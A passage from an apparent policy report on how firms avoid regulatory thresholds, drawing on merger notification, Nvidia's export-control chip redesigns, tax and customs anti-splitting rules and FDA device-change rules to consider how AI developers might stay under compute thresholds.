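AI thresholds also rely on figures that companies calculate themselves. If developers' reported compute totals clustered just below 10²⁵ FLOP, officials would need another source to tell whether developers had used less compute in training or reported less than they used. Cloud providers' records of chip time could serve the same purpose as the French payroll data, but not for developers that own their chips.

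### What companies do when a merger escapes review

American merger control resembles AI safety review more closely, because its threshold determines which deals officials examine in advance. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. Competition law applies to smaller mergers too, but officials have to find those themselves.

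The main threshold for merger notification rose from $10 million to $50 million in 2001, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notification, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. There was no such rise in larger mergers between competitors, so a general merger boom is an unlikely explanation.

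Companies also seem to disclose less about exempt deals than they used to. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, of which nearly 60% had no published price. The numbers of deals with and without published prices followed similar trends until 2001. By 2011, the number without a price had risen by nearly 50% relative to the number with one.

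Wollmann checked whether the deals with missing prices were simply too small to interest anyone. Public companies must report their total spending on acquisitions each year, so if a company reported $40 million and made one acquisition, that deal presumably cost $40 million. Most of the prices he could infer this way were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have required notification under the original law.

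An increase in mergers does not prove harm, since some mergers make companies more efficient. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) made this criticism of Wollmann's first study. His later work on kidney dialysis, which he summarises in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers it. The summary covers about 4,000 changes in the ownership of dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017.

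When a reportable deal would have left a local market highly concentrated, officials made the buyer give up the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. For exempt deals, the rate was close to zero even when the buyer gained a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The cost figure excludes companies' compliance costs, and dialysis markets are unusually local, so the ratio of benefits to costs may be much lower elsewhere.

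These studies show how companies behave once they are exempt, but not that companies changed their deals to become exempt. A developer that split up its retraining to avoid review would be doing something closer to changing a deal.

#### Deals priced just below the line

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked for such changes in American deals from 2001 to 2019. They found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold, but no comparable excess in hotels and real estate, which are always exempt, or around the following year's threshold. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) adds that the excess moved each year with the threshold. Few explanations other than the threshold itself could account for all these results.

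The parties may have kept the price down through the other terms of the contracts. Buyers in these deals were more likely to keep the target's chief executive, pay in cash, and include earnouts, which are payments that depend on later performance and so leave some discretion over the deal's official value. A seller might accept a lower price in return for such terms. Deals between direct competitors were also more likely to fall just below the line, and industry profit margins were 1.1 percentage points higher after these deals than after similar ones just above it. The evidence on consumer prices is much weaker because it comes from only three acquisitions.

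Kepler and colleagues calculate that reviewing all the suspicious deals would have increased the government's in-depth investigations by only 4% to 6%. Bunching is therefore a small part of what the exemption leaves unreviewed. Wollmann found no bunching in his dialysis data, which he attributed to the legal risk of deliberate avoidance.

Unreviewed deals can have consequences even when nobody manipulated their size. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, studied unreported acquisitions of publicly listed companies, where manipulation of deal size is unlikely. Compared with reported mergers, these were followed by less research spending, fewer patents and less competition. A regulator that looked only for evidence of avoidance would miss these deals, and would also miss an AI model that became dangerous through ordinary updates.

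### What the merger rule against avoidance covers

Under Rule 801.90, American regulators can disregard a transaction or other device that companies use to avoid merger notification, and must apply the law to the substance of the deal. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes enforcement as sporadic and limited to fairly clear cases.

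In several cases from 1988, an investor wanted to buy shares in a company without alerting it. The investor bought some shares, and an investment bank bought more under an agreement that let either side transfer them to the investor later. Neither holding was large enough to require notification on its own. The government argued that the bank was acting for the investor, so it counted their shares together. Donald Trump, one of the investors, agreed to pay $750,000.

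Canon used a more elaborate arrangement to buy Toshiba's medical business in 2016. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left too little time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares for a nominal price. Canon used the options only after officials had cleared the deal. The government said that Canon had been the real owner from the start, because it alone stood to gain or lose from the business. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each.

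After that case, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed judging a deal's structure by the benefit that motivated it. If the benefit came from avoiding or delaying notification, the structure was a device for avoidance, even if the company had a legitimate reason for wanting that benefit. If the benefit was unrelated to notification, such as a tax saving, the rule did not apply.

HSF Kramer argues that this test is too simple. In its view, companies may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold, even specifically to avoid notification, because the buyer does acquire less than the law specifies. If that is correct, the rule does not prohibit most of the bunching that Kepler and colleagues measured, unless the buyer secretly pays the rest of the price in another form. A similar rule for AI would probably allow a developer to stop training at 0.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it might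 apply if the developer had arranged for another company to finish the training.

An AI chip deal shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a licence to the technology of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired its founder and many of its engineers. The companies did not notify the government, because the licence was non-exclusive and hiring is not an acquisition. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the structure might violate the avoidance rule. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees because Groq still operates, can license its technology to others, and did not act as a front for Nvidia. The law firm's reading fits past cases, but officials can learn little from those cases about a deal in which the most valuable asset may be the staff.

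### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia had earlier designed products around a different American threshold. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. The second limit, 600 gigabytes a second, mattered because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

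A chip had to reach both limits to be covered, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one. Its A100 chip exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later cut the data rate of the newer H100 from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

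The slower connections between chips reduced performance less than regulators presumably wanted. Engineers could partly compensate by organising the work so that chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for its R1 reasoning models, on 2,048 H800 chips.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a criterion. The new rule used total computing performance and performance per unit of chip area, and it covered both the A800 and the H800. The second measure made it harder to replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the rule's performance scale, just below a limit of 2,400. In April 2025, the government required a licence for the H20, though it later let some sales resume.

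This is the clearest evidence that a major AI company will redesign a product to fit a technical threshold. Nvidia was open about its purpose, and it would have had little reason to make the A800 and H20 without the export rules. But its incentive was far stronger than the one most AI safety laws create. Nvidia risked losing most of its advanced chip sales in China, whereas a developer that crosses California's compute threshold mainly has to publish and file documents. The chip case is therefore a better guide to how developers might respond to a licensing system than to a disclosure law like California's.

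The case also shows the weakness of setting a threshold on something a company can reduce without losing much of what its customers want, as Nvidia could with connection speed. The Commerce Department took a year to replace that measure, and Nvidia designed another product around the replacement. Compute may have the same weakness for AI models if developers can get most of the same improvement from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

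### Three disputes over AI models

Public disputes about AI models have so far concerned how companies label or interpret their releases. The first two disputes below involved voluntary commitments to publish safety information, and the third involved a law.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. Critics objected that it was much better at programming than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that it solved 54.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o.

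When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the following month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with users and was not more intelligent than o3, which already had a system card. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new website. Heidecke's argument is partly reasonable, since a weaker model is less likely to create a danger that the company has not already examined. But he compared GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's best model at the time, rather than with the model that GPT-4.1 replaced. Under that approach, a company could keep improving its cheaper models indefinitely without a full report on any of them, as long as each was less capable than its flagship.

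Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the international safety commitments it had made in Seoul in 2024. Google said that it was honouring those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

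Testing a model with a limited group before its full release is sensible, but anyone could use Google's model. The label delayed the publication of safety information, although that doesn't show Google chose it for that reason. S.B. 53 could raise a similar question because it does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. A company might claim that exclusion for a public experimental version, though the claim would be harder to justify once millions of people used the model for ordinary work.

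In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated S.B. 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developer's wishes, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

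OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. The company said that its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but the company also wrote the ambiguous rule and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. The tests were indirect because OpenAI had no established way to measure long-range autonomy. The dispute shows that a threshold in a company's framework can be as uncertain as the word "substantial" in a statute.

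The three complaints show that companies sometimes interpret a category in a way that reduces or delays what they have to publish. None alleged that a company had retrained a model in small steps, or stopped a training run early, to escape a review. The complaints are weaker evidence of avoidance than Nvidia's redesigned chips, because each company offered an ordinary reason for its decision.

### Why bunching among AI models would be hard to see

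The method that worked for British VAT would not work for AI models at present. There were only about 18 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026, according to CSIS's figures, compared with millions of tax records. With so few models, researchers cannot estimate how many would be just below a threshold without the law.

Outside estimates are also too imprecise to show whether models cluster just below a threshold, since even Epoch AI's best can be wrong by a factor of three. If five developers all stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below California's threshold, the estimates might range from about 3 × 10²⁵ to almost 3 × 10²⁶, which would hide the cluster. Even if several models had similar estimates, their developers might simply have had similar budgets.

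A change in the law would be a better test, as the annual changes in the merger threshold were. If the EU raised its threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and several developers that had been stopping training just below 10²⁵ began to stop just below the new figure, growing budgets alone would not explain such a precise shift. Internal documents could provide evidence from a single case, for example if a training plan gave the threshold as the reason for limiting compute.

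### Commercial reasons to use less pre-training compute

A fall in pre-training compute is not, by itself, a sign that a firm is avoiding a review threshold. The most prominent example of such a fall is GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons for this even without a review threshold.

Reinforcement learning had begun to improve models more cheaply than additional pre-training. Smaller models also cost less to run. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much computation in service as in training after about 30 trillion tokens of use. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in a month. Halving the number of parameters would halve the daily computation, which can matter much more to a developer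 than the cost of the original training.

OpenAI's prices reflect this difference. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost software developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. OpenAI had already decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers because GPT-4.1 performed about as well on many tasks at a much lower cost. The large price gap suggests that the bigger model was expensive to run, although prices don't directly measure computing costs.

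Using less compute helps a developer avoid review only if it brings the total below a threshold. A reduction from 4 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would leave a model above both the European and the Californian thresholds, so the developer would have no legal reason to make it. A reduction from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be more suspicious, but the developer could still have made it to save on running costs.

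## How do tax and customs rules stop activity being split to stay under a limit?

Tax and customs officials, like AI regulators, can rarely tell why someone stopped just short of a limit. Some tax and customs rules therefore count related activity together whatever the reason for the split, while others require an official or a court to decide what people were trying to achieve. Rules about purpose can cover arrangements that nobody foresaw, but each case takes more evidence and the outcome is harder to predict.

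### Counting over time

The British threshold for VAT registration is £90,000 of taxable turnover, according to *Register for VAT*, the government's guide for traders. *Who should register for VAT*, more detailed guidance from the UK tax authority, HMRC, requires traders to add up the previous 12 months' sales at the end of every month. Suppose a caterer sells £30,000 of meals from January to June, £55,000 from July to December, £55,000 in the next six months and £30,000 in the six after that. Her sales are £85,000 in each calendar year but £110,000 in the 12 months to the second June, so she must register.

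Traders must also register if they expect sales in the next 30 days alone to exceed the threshold, without waiting for the month-end total. A new company therefore can't lawfully avoid registering by filling one very large order and closing before the month-end count.

The total is easy to calculate because traders already record their sales, and HMRC doesn't have to ask why sales rose or fell. A trader who exceeds the threshold in an unusual year can stay unregistered by showing that sales over the next 12 months will not exceed a slightly lower figure, £88,000. Anyone who fails to register on time owes VAT from the date they should have registered, and deliberately avoiding registration can bring a penalty equal to the unpaid tax.

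Sales made before a business changes hands can still count towards the VAT registration threshold. Someone who takes over a business that was, or should have been, registered must add the seller's previous 12 months of sales to their own. A buyer with sales of £50,000 who takes over a registered business with sales of £60,000 has to register on the day of the transfer. A buyer who cannot get the figures from the seller can ask HMRC for them.

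Sales more than 12 months old no longer count toward the limit. This makes sense for a tax that depends on a business's current size, but it would not suit a quantity that accumulates, such as training compute.

### Counting related people and companies together

A trader can still get around a test that applies to each business separately by owning several businesses. American tax law deals with this mainly through ownership percentages. Until 2018, the federal tax on company profits started at 15% on the first $50,000 and then rose. One company with $500,000 of profit owed $170,000, but ten companies with $50,000 each would have owed $75,000 in total. Congress therefore made the companies in a "controlled group" share one set of lower rates.

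A flat rate has since replaced those bands, but similar ownership tests still apply to other limits. For example, an employer with at least 50 full-time employees must offer health insurance or risk a penalty. Three restaurants with 20 full-time employees each count as one employer of 60 if the same person owns them all.

A parent and its subsidiary belong to the same controlled group if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary. An exact percentage makes the rule quick to apply, but owners can avoid it by holding slightly less. In *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982), Arthur Vogel controlled both a fertiliser company and a popcorn company. He owned about 77% of the fertiliser company, and its other shareholder owned none of the popcorn company. The Supreme Court held that only people with shares in both companies counted towards the required 80%, so the two companies were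 not a controlled group. To avoid the rule this way, an owner must give an outsider a real share of one company's profits.

British law relies less on percentages. HMRC, the tax authority, can direct that several people be treated as one taxable business if their combined sales exceed the VAT threshold and their separation is artificial. HMRC's internal manual *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation* describes three common kinds of split. One person may sell the drinks in a pub while another sells the food. A chain of launderettes may divide its shops among different owners. A series of companies may each trade until turnover approaches the threshold, then stop. HMRC can treat even these successive companies as one business, because the law covers activities that people carried on "concurrently or previously".

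HMRC must consider the financial, economic and organisational links between the people involved when deciding whether a separation is artificial. The *Value Added Tax Act 1994* originally also required officials to be satisfied that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the arrangement, but Parliament removed that condition in 1997. Officials can now rely on facts such as shared premises, staff and bank accounts, which are easier to prove than a motive.

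A direction takes effect only from its date or later, so the traders keep any tax they had already saved. From then on, each of them is liable for all the VAT the combined business owes. If they later bring in another person to take some of the sales, HMRC can add that person from the day he or she began trading. People who split a business for the first time therefore risk little more than losing the benefit, but they can't gain another exempt period by splitting it again.

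HMRC can collect tax for earlier years if it proves that there was only ever one business, but this is much harder. It warns staff that a few facts and a best judgement will not be enough, and says it has lost cases, even against weak arguments, because it had too little information. Tribunals also give great weight to what the traders intended. If the traders meant to run separate businesses and genuinely tried to do so, HMRC expects to lose, although it can then consider a direction for the future.

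Even small businesses can require this much work. In *Pemberton & Anor (t/a The Sandwich Box Plus) v Revenue and Customs* (2005), the VAT and Duties Tribunals had to decide whether a couple had artificially separated one business. The husband ran a takeaway sandwich bar, and he and his wife ran an outside-catering business from the same premises. Officials must also look into a split if they suspect that a trader asking to leave the VAT register made it to avoid tax. Under HMRC's *VATDREG08450*, they must not cancel the registration until they are satisfied that the split is genuine.

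### Counting across contracts and places

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, usually a fixed place of business. The model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) exempts places that a company uses only for preparatory or auxiliary work, such as storing goods. A company could exploit this by dividing one operation among several places that each did only exempt work. The OECD's *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015) proposed changes to the model treaty to prevent this.

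Under the resulting rule, Article 5(4.1), officials look at the operation as a whole. A place loses its exemption if the company, or a closely related one, does complementary work in the same country as part of a cohesive business. This applies only if one of the places is already a permanent establishment or the combined work goes beyond preparation or support. Suppose a foreign furniture maker has a shop and a warehouse that supplies it, both in the same country. The warehouse alone might be exempt, but it is taxable too because the shop is a permanent establishment and the two work together.

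The OECD's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures to Prevent BEPS*, which adds this rule to existing treaties, treats companies as closely related if one controls the other or the same people control both. Owning more than 50% is enough by itself, but officials can also find control based on the facts of a case. This combination of a percentage and a general test would have covered Vogel's two companies.

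A building site becomes a permanent establishment after 12 months under the OECD's model convention, and after six under the United Nations' model. According to OECD commentary reproduced by the United Nations (2019), some contractors working on the continental shelf divided their contracts into parts shorter than the time limit and gave each part to a different company in the same group. The convention counters this by adding together the periods that closely related companies spend on connected work at the same site, provided that each period exceeds 30 days. Three sister companies that each work for five months, one after another, therefore total 15 months.

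Pausing the work doesn't restart the count. In the commentary's example, a road builder starts on 1 May, stops on 1 November because of bad weather or a shortage of materials, resumes on 1 February and finishes on 1 June. All 13 months count, including the three in which nobody worked. Later repairs under a guarantee normally don't count, though India would include those made shortly after completion.

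Officials still have to judge whether two pieces of work are connected. The United Nations lists several relevant facts, such as whether the customers were the same or related, whether the same employees did the work, and whether the parties would have signed a single contract if tax had not mattered. Judging the last one means imagining what the parties would otherwise have done, so there is still some room to argue about purpose even under a counting rule.

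Adding periods together doesn't help when a single short job is very valuable. Some developing countries oppose the time limits altogether because modern methods let a foreign builder earn a large profit in a few months. The OECD (2025) has since offered governments an optional rule with a lower threshold for companies that explore for or extract natural resources. Governments can also opt out of the convention's rules on fragmentation and contract splitting, so whether those rules apply depends on the treaty.

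### Joining the steps of one plan

American courts have a more flexible tool, the step transaction doctrine, which lets them treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. The doctrine grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business. If the company had given her those shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, which passed the shares to her. She then sold them and claimed the lighter tax treatment that the law gave to a corporate reorganisation.

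Each step followed the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court still upheld the tax on a dividend, because the second company had never done any business and existed only to pass on the shares.

Courts have since developed three tests for deciding whether to treat separate steps as one transaction. The strictest requires a **binding commitment**, so that whoever took the first step was already legally bound to take the later ones. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company passed about 57% of a new company's shares to its own shareholders in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as one distribution because nothing in 1961 had obliged the company to complete it. Lawyers can apply this test with some confidence, but it is easy to escape because a company that intends to carry out every step itself need not sign a contract promising to do so.

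Under the **end result** test, a court treats steps as a single transaction if people planned them that way from the outset. The plan can be informal, but the court needs evidence of what people intended at the time. The **mutual interdependence** test depends more on the steps themselves. Judges ask whether one step would have been pointless without the others, as setting up Gregory's six-day company would have been. This test is less useful when each step was worth taking on its own, even if together they achieved something the law meant to tax.

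In two tax cases involving McDonald's, the outcome depended on what restaurant owners had intended. In both, the owners exchanged their businesses for McDonald's shares and sold nearly all the shares within about eight months. If they had planned to sell from the start, the two steps together amounted to selling the restaurants for cash. In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), an appeals court treated the steps as one transaction because the owners had wanted cash all along. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court treated them as separate because it accepted that the Penrods had meant to keep the shares and later changed their minds.

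The transactions in the two cases looked much alike on paper, and the final decisions came about a decade after the sales. In the first case, McDonald's wanted the steps combined because that gave it larger deductions, and the government argued for keeping them separate. A doctrine for combining steps can therefore help the companies it was meant to restrain, if they can legally invoke it.

### Judging purpose and substance

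Congress wrote a related doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than that effect. If either condition is not met, the taxpayer owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the transaction, even if they acted in good faith on a lawyer's advice.

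The section leaves courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant. In 2023, a federal court in Colorado applied it to Liberty Global, a telecommunications group that used a series of internal transactions to claim a deduction of about $2.4 billion. The court rejected the company's argument that each transaction was an ordinary corporate step and so outside the doctrine. The company did not argue that the transactions had a real purpose besides tax. As in the McDonald's cases, judges must decide how much of a series to look at before they can assess its purpose.

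Tax officials have been cautious about using section 7701(o). Until 2022, an examiner needed a senior executive's approval to raise it, and courts have decided few cases under it.

The UK's 2013 general anti-abuse rule is deliberately narrower. It lets HMRC cancel a tax advantage if obtaining it was a main purpose of an abusive arrangement. The law calls an arrangement abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under what lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still allow it if a reasonable person could disagree.

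Before HMRC can apply the rule, it must generally consult an independent advisory panel whose members have experience of tax and business. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a scheme that used gold bullion to reward employees, and at most a few dozen since. Nearly all have gone against the taxpayer, which suggests that HMRC brings only extreme cases, as the law intended, and that the rule does little about milder forms of splitting.

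The rule does not apply to VAT, for which HMRC relies on a similar doctrine that European judges developed. In one of their cases, one company leased vehicles to customers and another in the same group charged separately for finance and insurance, which were exempt from VAT. The judges thought this split could be an abuse if its essential aim was a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the law. According to HMRC's *VATSC11114*, there is no single definition of "artificial", but an arrangement is generally artificial if the contracts don't match the economic reality.

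Tax treaties contain a broader rule, the principal purpose test. A government can deny a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The company can keep the benefit by showing that granting it fits the treaty's object and purpose. Under an optional clause in some treaties, officials can restore a benefit that the company would have received without the arrangement.

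In one of the OECD's examples, a contractor splits a 22-month power plant project into two 11-month contracts and has a newly formed subsidiary sign the second, so neither company reaches the 12-month limit. To apply the principal purpose test, officials must show that it is reasonable to infer a tax motive. The rule on splitting contracts instead lets them add the lengths of the two contracts together. The commentary reproduced by the United Nations accepts either method, but advises governments whose treaties lack the purpose test to adopt a rule that adds contract lengths together.

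The main objection to all these rules is that they make the law uncertain. A taxpayer can comply with every written provision and still lose in court years later because a judge disapproves of the overall plan. Courts have published few decisions on the principal purpose test, so companies have little guidance. The objection is especially serious for section 7701(o), where a taxpayer who guesses wrongly also faces an automatic penalty. The British panel and its published opinions reduce the uncertainty but add months to each case.

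Some uncertainty is useful, since an adviser can design a scheme around an exact limit much more easily than around a general principle. But the small number of cases could mean either that these rules deter avoidance or that officials find them too difficult to use. The rules work better against unusual schemes than against thousands of similar splits, for which a counting rule takes far less work to apply.

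### Punishing the splitting itself

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. A bank adds together the deposits it knows a customer made on the same business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of ten days can therefore put $90,000 into an account without triggering this report.

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a bank report, an offence called structuring, rather than requiring banks to count over a longer period. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The offence depends on the depositor's purpose, so it has no minimum amount or fixed period that a depositor could exploit. It applies even if the money was obtained legally and the depositor owes no tax.

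In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered what a person must know to be guilty of splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting rules. Ratzlaf had brought $100,000 in cash to a casino to pay part of a gambling debt. After the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment over $10,000, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports, but said he had not known that splitting the money was illegal.

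The court ruled for him five to four, because the statute punished only people who broke the law "willfully". The majority pointed out that people may have innocent reasons to avoid a report, such as fear that burglars will learn about their cash. Later in 1994, Congress removed the requirement to show that the person knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors still had to prove that the person knew about the reports and meant to avoid them.

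The change made convictions easier, but it also put people who had nothing to hide at risk. Tax officials could seize money from an account through a civil case against the money itself, without charging its owner with a crime. In 2013, they took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that larger ones caused paperwork for the bank. The government later dropped the case and returned the money, but she went without it for more than a year.

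Cases like Hinders's were common. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that, of the structuring seizures from 2012 to 2014 that it could assess, about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. Such cases appealed to investigators because bank records showed the pattern of deposits and the owners often couldn't afford to fight. The tax authority said in 2014 that it would generally stop seizing legally earned money for structuring, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

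These cases show the danger of treating a pattern as proof of a harmful purpose, though they don't show that every penalty for splitting is unjust. A shop that takes $9,000 in cash each day makes the same deposits as a smuggler who deliberately divides a larger sum. If the bank added up deposits over a month, it would report both, and neither would commit an offence by depositing the money. However, the bank would also file many more reports about ordinary shops.

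### Abolishing the exemption

The United States used to let low-value imports enter free of duty and with very little paperwork. This exemption, known as de minimis, meant customs officers did not have to collect duties smaller than the cost of collecting them. Congress raised the limit from $200 to $800 in 2016.

The law already contained two protections against splitting. The $800 limit applied to everything one person imported in a day, whatever their purpose, so a buyer could not avoid it by dividing a $2,000 purchase into three parcels that arrived on the same day. The exemption also did not apply if someone sent a single order in separate lots for the purpose of obtaining it.

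Neither protection affected the business that grew most. Suppose a retailer imports 100,000 dresses worth $20 each in shipping containers. It must declare $2 million of goods and, at a duty rate of 10%, pay $200,000. If it sends each dress from a foreign warehouse to a different customer, each customer counts as the importer of $20 of goods, and no duty is due. The retailer has not split any orders, and the law added up each customer's purchases but not the seller's shipments.

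The number of exempt parcels rose from about 139 million in the 2015 financial year to 1.36 billion in 2024, or nearly four million a day. Online retailers such as Shein and Temu, which ship directly from China, accounted for much of the increase. Many of their parcels would also have qualified under the old $200 limit, so the higher limit was not the only cause. Customs officers could inspect only a tiny share of the exempt parcels, and the short declarations often included little detail about the contents.

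President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025, and for goods from all other countries on 29 August. He cited both drug smuggling and duty avoidance. Congress meanwhile voted to repeal the exemption's legal basis from July 2027. Without the exemption, a seller gains nothing by splitting a shipment to stay below $800, and officials no longer have to decide whether separate parcels belong together.

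However, someone then has to process every parcel. Many foreign postal services had no system for collecting American duties when the change took effect. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, reported that postal traffic to the United States on 29 August was 81% lower than a week earlier. Postal operators in dozens of countries had suspended some or all services. The fall was partly temporary, and longer notice would probably have made it smaller.

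Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2024), in *The Value of De Minimis Imports*, estimated that abolishing the exemption would also cost American consumers between $10.9 billion and $13 billion a year. Poorer households would bear a disproportionate share because they bought more of the cheap goods that came directly from China. The estimate does not count any benefit from stopping dangerous goods, and it predates the much higher tariffs of 2025.

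After the abolition, genuine gifts worth up to $100 could still enter duty-free, as could up to $200 of goods that travellers carried with them. So customs officers still have to check whether a $90 parcel is a gift or a purchase.

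## How do product and environmental regulators handle many small changes?

Tax and customs officials mostly add up separate sales, contracts or parcels. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and factories face a problem more like the one retraining poses, because they approve something and its owner then keeps changing it. They must decide which earlier version to compare a change with, how far back to count changes, and who makes the comparison.

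### Medical devices and the last cleared version

Most medical devices that need review before sale in the United States go through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device that is legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. The riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, normally need premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

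Once FDA has cleared a device, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. "Significantly" is as vague as "substantially" is in California's AI law, but FDA tells manufacturers which earlier version to compare a changed device with, while California leaves that choice to developers. In its non-binding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), FDA asks manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, and to apply again once the combined effect of all the changes since then meets the test.

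For example, if the maker of a surgical drill raises its speed by 5% in each of four successive versions, it has to assess the total increase of about 22%. Changes add up until the next clearance, however long that takes.

The manufacturer makes this assessment itself. If it decides that it doesn't need a new clearance, it records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can ask to see. Its next application must also describe earlier changes to anything the first application covered, so FDA eventually learns about some changes it did not review. But a manufacturer that wrongly decides it needs no clearance may keep selling the device until an inspection or an injury reveals the mistake.

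The test covers improvements as well as new dangers. A manufacturer that redesigns a device to reduce a known risk will probably need a clearance, and cannot sell the new version until it gets one. The redesign can fail or cause new problems, which is a good reason to review it, but patients have to use the old version in the meantime. FDA reduces the delay slightly by letting manufacturers introduce independent minor changes while they wait.

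#### How cleared devices drift away from tested ones

Between clearances, the 510(k) rules compare each change with the last cleared version of the device, so a manufacturer can't escape review by dividing a change into steps. But the review itself allows gradual drift, because FDA compares the device with a predicate, which may have reached the market through comparison with a still older device. Each clearance also gives the manufacturer a new reference for later changes and gives other companies a new predicate. Over several generations, devices can come to differ greatly from the last one that anybody tested thoroughly.

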